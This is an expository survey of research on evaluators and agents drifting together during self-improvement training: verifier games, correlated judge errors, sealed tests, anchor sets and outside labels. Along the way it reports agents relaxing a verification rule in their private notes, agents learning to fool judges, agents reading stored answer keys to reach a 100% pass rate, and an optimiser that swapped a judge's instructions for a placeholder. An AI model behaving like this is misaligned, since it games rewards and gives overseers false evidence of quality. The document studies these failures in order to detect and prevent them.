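A verifier that earns rewards for correct verdicts can learn to stop checking. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu et al., 2026) studied this with two copies of a language model that work together for ten episodes. In each episode, both agents solve a task and then check each other's work. An agent may accept the other's work only if it has received the complete work log. The logs usually have 3,000 to 17,000 characters, but an agent can send only about 1,000, so the complete log never arrives and the only permitted verdict is to reject.

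After each episode, both agents learn how they scored. Every verdict that matches the truth earns 10 points, whether or not the agent had evidence for it. If the work is correct with probability p, accepting it without evidence earns 10p points on average and rejecting it earns 10(1 − p). At p = 0.7, that is 7 points for accepting and 3 for rejecting. A verifier without evidence therefore scores best by accepting everything when the work is right more than half the time. At p = 0.7, its verdicts would be 70% accurate, but its J would be zero.

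A better agent makes this incentive stronger. Luo and colleagues used a model that solved about 87% of its tasks, so accepting everything earned 8.7 points on average and rejecting everything earned 1.3.

An extra penalty for accepting wrong work can restore the incentive to reject, but only if it is large enough. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one costs 1 point, with a further penalty λ for accepting wrong work. Luo and colleagues show that accepting without evidence still pays better whenever λ is below

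(4p − 2)/(1 − p).

This threshold is 2.7 at p = 0.7, about 11 at p = 0.87 and 36 at p = 0.95, so a developer would have to keep raising the penalty as the agent improved.

The drift took place in the agents' memory, since their parameters stayed fixed during the ten episodes. Each agent wrote a private note after every episode and could read it later. Agents usually followed the rule at first, learned that they had rejected correct work, and wrote that they should be less strict. In the original experiments with this game (Shi et al., 2026), 98 of 100 agents based on Qwen3.6 wrote such a note before they first accepted work without the log. An agent that had been rejecting switched to accepting 63.8% of the time after a note that relaxed the rule, and 11.4% of the time after other notes.

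A developer reading the feedback would think that checking had improved. When 87% of the work is correct, an agent that rejects everything gives the right verdict only 13% of the time, while one that accepts everything is right 87% of the time. The private notes are more revealing, because in them the agents openly explained why they were relaxing the rule.

Luo and colleagues removed the incentive by training the model with a different reward:

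| | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| With the complete log | +1 | −1 |
| Without the log, accepting | −1 | −1 |
| Without the log, rejecting | 0 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting now earns a higher reward for every value of p. An agent can earn a higher reward by getting the log and judging the work correctly than by always rejecting.

Qwen3.6-27B was trained on games of six episodes and tested on ten new sequences of ten episodes. The share of episodes in which both agents accepted work without the log fell from 65.0% to 1.0%, with no detectable change in how well the agents solved their own tasks. The trained agents still received the old feedback, which marked most of their rejections as wrong. When the agents could send complete logs, the share of verdicts that accepted work on the basis of the log rose from 40.5% to 50.5%, so the agents had not learned to reject everything.

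This remedy needs a reliable check that the evidence arrived. In this case, a program compared the log with the messages in short segments, character by character. It is much easier to confirm that a verifier has received a complete log than that it has understood a complicated argument.

Accepting everything is stable once both agents do it. At p = 0.7, if one of them went back to the rule, its average reward per verdict would fall from 7 points to 3. The agents would still score more when their work was correct, so the quality of their work need not fall, but they would no longer catch mistakes.

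Researchers in coevolution, where competing programs evolve together, described similar outcomes long before. Ficici and Pollack (1998) studied "mediocre stable states", in which the players settle into weak strategies instead of pushing each other to improve. They traced several such states to flaws in the rules of the game and in how the players interact. The remedies in *V1* and *PROVE* also target the rules, by changing which verdicts can earn a reward.

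### Shared blind spots

Kim and colleagues found that separate models can share mistakes even when they have no incentive to agree. In co-training, such mistakes can spread through the labels. If a developer uses a second judge to correct the evaluator, that judge can correct only the verdicts it disagrees with. A mistake that the evaluator and the second judge both accept enters the evaluator's next training set, and the agent keeps earning rewards for it.

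Adding judges gives less protection than you would expect from how many there are. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli treated the most common choice among 100 people as the correct answer for each pair.

The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same questions. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

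effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation),

where k is the number of judges. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 therefore count as 9/4.128, or 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% in a simulation where judges with the same error rates erred independently. The best single judge reached 71.8% on this dataset and beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points on the other two datasets Kohli tested. A developer would need trusted labels to know which judge was best.

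Even on the 319 pairs where all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 29, or 9.1%. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. If a developer trained a new evaluator only on unanimous verdicts, about one label in eleven would be wrong, and the developer could not find the wrong ones by having the same panel vote again. Without an outside check, these labels would look especially trustworthy because models from seven companies had agreed on them.

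Some of the questions were ambiguous, so the most common human choice was not always the only reasonable one. But the judges also shared errors on clearer questions. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges still counted as only 2.67 votes, and on RewardBench they counted as 1.99.

Kohli tried several ways to make the judges more independent of one another. Asking them to reason before answering made their errors more similar and reduced the panel to 1.94 effective votes. Keeping only the best judge from each company left 1.93. The three pairs of judges with the most similar errors all came from different companies, so choosing judges from different companies does not guarantee independence.

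More sophisticated ways of combining the votes did not help much either. Kohli weighted the judges by accuracy and also used a statistical method that estimates each judge's typical mistakes. The stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Gupta and Joshi, however, cite a method that models the errors judges share and that beat majority voting on most benchmarks. They say nobody has tested either approach as a reward in reinforcement learning.

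Kohli calculates that halving the correlation to about 0.20 would raise the nine judges from 2.2 to 3.5 effective votes and close roughly half of the accuracy gap. How to build judges that differ this much is an open question. Kohli estimates that ten human labels carry more, between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes depending on the dataset.

These measurements come from fixed questions, so they don't show how shared mistakes grow while an agent trains. Gupta and Joshi describe one training experiment in which a separate judge served as the ground truth. Agents trained with judges that reasoned before answering learned to fool the separate judge as well, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing test. A developer who relied on the separate judge to detect reward hacking would have recorded the result as an improvement.

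## Checking progress with tests that training cannot influence

When an evaluator and an agent drift together, the training scores look the same as if the agent were improving. To tell drift from improvement, a developer needs a trusted check, which is a test or set of labels that neither the evaluator nor the agent can influence or train on.

*Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) proves that better evidence from inside the loop can't replace such a check. Suppose a rule decides whether to keep a new agent by looking only at how the old and new agents behave on the loop's own data. That behavior could be identical in two worlds, one where the new agent does better on unseen cases and one where it does worse. If the rule keeps the new agent 80% of the time, it is wrong 20% of the time in the first world and 80% in the second. The two error rates add up to 100% for any such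 rule, as they would for a coin toss, even if the evaluator scores the loop's own data perfectly. This is a worst case, since gains on familiar data often carry over to new data, but only outside evidence can show whether they did.

### Sealing the evaluator

Huang and colleagues implement this idea in a procedure called SealedLoop. Before each round of training, called a generation, the developer fixes the test cases, the scoring method and the rule for drawing cases. The loop cannot access any of these and uses its own evaluator to train a new agent. After training, the sealed evaluator compares the old and new agents on the same cases. The loop receives only the decision to keep the new agent or restore the old one.

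If the training process had access to the test cases, it could fit the agent to them, and the test scores would then show a gain that exists only on those cases. Huang and colleagues therefore hid the sealed files from every training process and later checked whether any of them had accessed the files.

The loop's evaluator reports one gain and the sealed evaluator measures another. The difference has two parts:

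reported gain − sealed gain = judge error + transfer gap.

The judge error is the reported gain minus the true gain on the loop's own data. The transfer gap is that true gain minus the gain on the sealed cases. Suppose the reported gain is 5 points, the true gain on the loop's data is 2 points, and the agent's score on the sealed cases falls by 3 points. The judge error is then 3 points and the transfer gap is 5. A better evaluator could remove the judge error but not the transfer gap.

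### A test that can stop at any time

The sealed evaluator runs both agents on one case at a time and records the new agent's true score minus the old agent's. After each case, it computes an interval for the average difference. The new agent stays if the whole interval lies above zero. The old agent returns if the whole interval lies below zero or if the interval still includes zero when the budget runs out.

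Ordinary 95% confidence intervals would not work here, because every additional look is another chance to mistake luck for a real gain. SealedLoop instead uses intervals based on betting. The method can be pictured as a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the average difference has some particular value. If the claim is true, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The interval contains every value against which the gambler has not yet reached $20. With a probability of at least 95%, all the intervals therefore contain the true gain, however often the developer looks, so the chance of keeping a worse agent is at most 5% per generation.

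The proof assumes that the cases are independent of each other and of both agents. The cases in the experiments came from limited pools and were not fully independent, so Huang and colleagues also simulated the test using the same sampling as in their experiments. In the simulation, the test accepted an agent with no real gain in at most 1.2% of generations.

### Robots that almost reach the basket

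In the first experiment, a simulated robot arm learned to put groceries in a basket. A classifier labeled each attempt as a success or failure based on the final camera images. The agent trained on the attempts labeled successful, and the classifier then trained on its own labels. The sealed evaluator used the simulator's record of whether the object was in the basket.

In one generation, the classifier classified 65 of the agent's 196 failures as successes. In the examples the researchers show, the gripper still held the can at the edge of the basket, which looked like a success. A copy of the classifier from before the loop made the same mistake on these examples, so updating the classifier had not caused it.

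Updating the classifier did cause a different error. In one run, it trained on a batch of the agent's attempts that contained no failures. It then accepted all 36 failures of a later agent, while five models trained outside the loop rejected all 36. This is a simple form of joint drift, because the agent's success left the evaluator without the examples it needed to recognize failure. Such cases were rare, and using the original classifier throughout would have changed only 7 of 114 decisions.

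Over 45 generations, the classifier kept one agent that was worse than its predecessor and discarded three real improvements. However, using the sealed test to choose which agents to keep did not clearly produce better robots. On familiar starting positions, success rates rose by an average of 18 percentage points with the sealed test and 21 with the classifier. On new positions, the gains were 6 points with the sealed test and 2 with the classifier.

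### Drivers that do worse in an unseen city

The driving experiments show the transfer gap more clearly. The agents planned routes from recorded drives in Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and the sealed evaluator scored them from 0 to 1 on drives in Boston.

In runs that started from a published driving model, the new agents' scores rose by 0.047 to 0.058 on the loop's own evaluation data but fell by 0.075 to 0.107 in Boston. Huang and colleagues found that with a perfect evaluator, which would give the true scores on the loop's data, the same sequential test would have kept 8 of 15 new agents, all of which did worse in Boston. About 70% of the drop already appeared on unseen drives from the training cities, so the new city explains only part of it.

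The sealed test accepted none of these agents, nor any of the 45 from the main driving runs. A test that rejected everything would have done the same, so the researchers also tried the sealed test on 76 pairs of agents whose real difference they knew from the full Boston data. It accepted 11 of the 12 real gains, none of the 59 losses and none of the five pairs that were too close to call.

They also built a loop that gave the agent new expert drives to imitate, so they expected real progress. The table shows the final Boston scores for each kind of evidence they used to decide whether to keep a new agent.

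| Evidence for the decision | Score in Boston |
|---|---|
| Starting agent, for comparison | 0.638 |
| The loop's learned evaluator | 0.649 |
| Sealed test | 0.674 |
| True scores on the loop's own data | 0.689 |

The sealed test accepted all 11 first improvements on the starting agent, while the loop's evaluator accepted only one of them. But the sealed test left all 21 later candidates undecided, including many small real gains. True scores from inside the loop gave the best result here because the gains carried over to Boston. The sealed test protects against losses but misses some small improvements.

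The sequential test can also use more data than a simpler test. When the researchers compared both on the 76 pairs in many random orders, the sequential test found 11.2 of the 12 gains on average and used 53% of the data. A standard test that read 50 drives once found 10.8 and used 22%. The sequential test is mainly useful when the developer wants to decide during the test how much data to collect.

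### Asking people when two scores diverge

SealedLoop decides which agents to keep but does not repair the evaluator. *Scaling Verification for Self-Improvement in Embodied Reasoning* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar check to decide when the evaluator needs help from people. In its system, VeriFine, a driving agent explains its decisions in words. A judge scores whether the explanation fits the camera images and supports a safe action, and this score is the agent's reward.

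A separate anchor set contains 2,134 driving situations with explanations that experts have checked. A second judge, which stays frozen, compares the agent's explanations with these. Every 150 training steps, VeriFine computes

discrepancy = |change in judge reward − change in anchor score|.

If the reward rises by 3 points while the anchor score falls by 1, the discrepancy is 4. VeriFine also tracks whether the anchor score has stopped rising over the last four checks. When these signals suggest that the judge is limiting the agent's progress, the system selects cases from the current agent's outputs on which the judge seems uncertain or inconsistent, and people score them. An AI agent revises the judge's instructions to match the human scores and returns remaining disagreements to the people, who may change their scores. It accepts a revision only if the judge also stays accurate on older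 cases.

The first judge's scores correlated at 0.72 with human scores on the first set of test cases, but at only 0.07 on harder cases from a later agent. After the judge was revised, the correlation on the harder cases was 0.74. The drop to 0.07 probably exaggerates how much less reliable the first judge was on the later agent's work, because the selection favored cases on which the judge and people disagreed.

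The agent also learned more from the revised judges. With randomly selected training data and the same amount of training, training with the first judge lowered the agent's score from 60.6 to 58.7, while training with the second and third judges raised it to 65.3 and 68.5, respectively. Zhou and colleagues measured these scores on separate test cases with the frozen judge. They trained each agent from the same starting model, so the results show the value of a better judge but not whether the discrepancy signal finds the best time to ask for labels.

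VeriFine uses the agent's failures on the anchor set to choose new training data, so the anchor set influences training and is not a sealed test. The frozen judge is also a learned model whose scores have a correlation of 0.82 with human scores, so it can miss some failures.

### How much outside truth is enough

Outside information can also correct the rewards. In experiments with majority voting, the amount required varies widely. Training that relies on voting alone tends to collapse in long runs.

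*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) has the agent vote on an answer and then tries to prove that answer in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. If the proof succeeds, every attempt that gave that answer earns a reward. The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks.

| Source of reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
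| Majority vote | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| Vote with proof check | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
| Known answers | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |
| Vote with proof check, unproved majorities also rewarded | 28.26 | 30.55 | 34.16 |

Training with the proof check matched training on known answers, but only when the system responded to a failed proof by rewarding the other answers according to how many attempts gave them. Suppose four of eight attempts give a majority answer that isn't proved, two agree on a second answer, and the last two each give a different answer. Under GRPO, the second answer gets an advantage of +1.46, the two single answers get −1.37 each, and the majority answer gets about −0.04. This fallback therefore mostly withholds support from the majority answer and encourages the runner-up, which could be wrong. Giving no reward after a failed proof was safer than rewarding the majority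 answer, but less effective on average than the fallback.

Even the proofs were an imperfect check. Another program has to translate the problem and answer into Lean, and a valid proof of a mistranslated statement doesn't establish that the original answer is correct. Only 84.5% of the answers that passed were correct, compared with 75.9% for a language-model judge, although the judge recognized more of the correct answers. Gupta and Joshi describe an even less precise check, a tool-based verifier whose approvals were right only 25% to 39% of the time. Using its verdicts to weight the votes helped the system, but using them to discard answers did harm.

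A proof check examines one answer for every problem. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, instead buy correct answers for 20% of the problems. They choose problems by how much the true answer would change the update, which they measure as the distance between two lists of advantages, one from the vote and one from the truth:

gap = √(sum of squared differences between the advantages).

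If nine of 16 answers share a mistake and five are correct, the gap is 7.5. If none of the 16 is correct, the gap is 4, because the true answer would stop the agent from learning the mistake but the agent would have no correct answer to learn from. If the vote is right, the gap is zero and a label would change nothing.

Computing the gap requires the label, so the researchers' method, CARE, trains small classifiers to predict the gap from the agent's internal activity and the spread of its answers. CARE trains on votes that seem reliable, obtains labels for the problems with the largest predicted gap, and drops the rest. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3.

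| Labels used in training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 23.18 | 32.03 | 36.52 |
| 20% true labels at random, votes for the rest | 22.86 | 32.15 | 35.46 |
| 20% true labels where the real gap is largest, votes for the rest | 22.76 | 34.95 | 39.51 |
| CARE, 20% true labels | 25.67 | 37.07 | 43.59 |
| All true labels | 26.69 | 41.14 | 44.59 |

Targeted labels largely prevented the collapse, while random ones did not. But choosing the right problems explains only part of CARE's success, and much of the benefit comes from not training on doubtful labels. When the smallest model also trained on all the remaining votes, selecting labels with perfect knowledge of the gap worked no better than selecting them at random. Every selection method did better when Wang and colleagues removed those votes and trained only on the purchased labels.

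At the other extreme, Egashira and colleagues needed a perfect checker on every second step to prevent collapse in their arithmetic task. The required share of true labels depends on what the agent learns from the other labels, so no fixed share is enough in general.

### What to measure during training

A developer who lacks the resources to correct the rewards can still measure whether they remain accurate. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting an evaluator's error rates on the agent's own outputs at the start and end of training. More frequent measurements would show when the evaluator begins to fail.

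Detecting a rise in the evaluator's false-positive rate need not take many labels at first, but it takes more as the agent's errors become rarer. To detect a rise from 20% to 40% at two standard errors, a developer needs about 40 wrong outputs from each of the two points in training. That means labeling about 80 outputs each time if half the agent's outputs are wrong, and about 400 once only a tenth are. Testing the current evaluator on saved outputs as well can show whether the evaluator has changed or only the agent's mistakes have.

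The second measurement is a reward that the agent does not train on, ideally one based on true answers. It can reveal reward hacking. Gupta and Joshi also recommend reporting both the best and the final version of the agent, because reporting only the best would hide a later collapse. Automated searches for reward hacking can supplement these scores but are less dependable. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, an auditing agent flagged all six hacked runs, but in another, a language model used to look for hacking in programming tasks remained poor at detecting hacks that depended on the meaning of the code.

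Researchers can test an evaluator directly by giving it outputs with planted errors. For a robot-navigation task, Zhou and colleagues had a model introduce errors into correct explanations, changing the movement or the objects mentioned, and people then reviewed the altered explanations. The share of such errors that a judge accepts estimates its false-positive rate. This estimate may be too low, because training reinforces mistakes that the judge misses, including kinds that nobody thought to plant.

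Developers can also plant tests that no honest agent can pass, so that a perfect score is evidence of cheating. Wahi (2026) calls these "canary cases" in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*. An example would be a sum stored with a deliberately wrong answer, which an agent would give only if it had read the answer key. Some agents in Wahi's systems did find stored answers, and achieved a 100% pass rate when their true rate was 68%.

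Another of Wahi's examples shows why such tests should cover the scoring software too. A program that was supposed to improve a judge's instructions replaced them with a placeholder. The judge then produced no readable ratings, so the software gave everything a default rating of 3 out of 5. These default ratings were closer to the reference ratings than the judge's real ratings had been, with an average error of 0.92 instead of 0.96, so the system selected the placeholder as an improvement. Wahi now lets fixed checks overrule the judge's approval. The account is a field report on small test suites, so it shows that these failures happen but not how often.

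### Where trusted checks run out

Each use of a sealed test reveals something about it. SealedLoop's robot experiments tested every generation from new starting conditions, but its driving experiments reused the same Boston data, so the loop received one yes-or-no decision based on that data per generation. One such decision reveals little, but a developer who sees detailed scores and adjusts the training to improve them can gradually fit the agent to the test.

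Testing many candidates also raises the chance of accepting one that is no real improvement, even with new cases each time. If a developer tests 20 agents that are no better than the current one, a 5% error limit for each test allows one false acceptance on average. A stricter limit reduces this risk but requires more cases to confirm a real gain.

Trusted results can also be slow to collect. Huang and colleagues compared two versions of a driving model in a real van, with a safety driver who did not know which version was in control. The version with additional reinforcement learning got further into a curve in all six pairs of drives, by 10.4 meters on average, though neither version completed the curve. Six pairs were still too few for their sequential test to be conclusive.

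The shortage of trusted labels is most serious when the agent surpasses people. The simulator recorded whether the can was in the basket, and the mathematics problems had known answers, but nobody has such a record for a long argument that experts can't follow. A judge no more accurate than the agent can at best halve the number of trusted labels needed to measure the agent, so it can't make up for the shortage alone. Proofs and physical experiments can provide answers that people could not have given, but only when someone can translate the question faithfully into formal language or test it safely. For other questions, hiding the labels from training keeps the agent from fitting them, but the labels may still be wrong.
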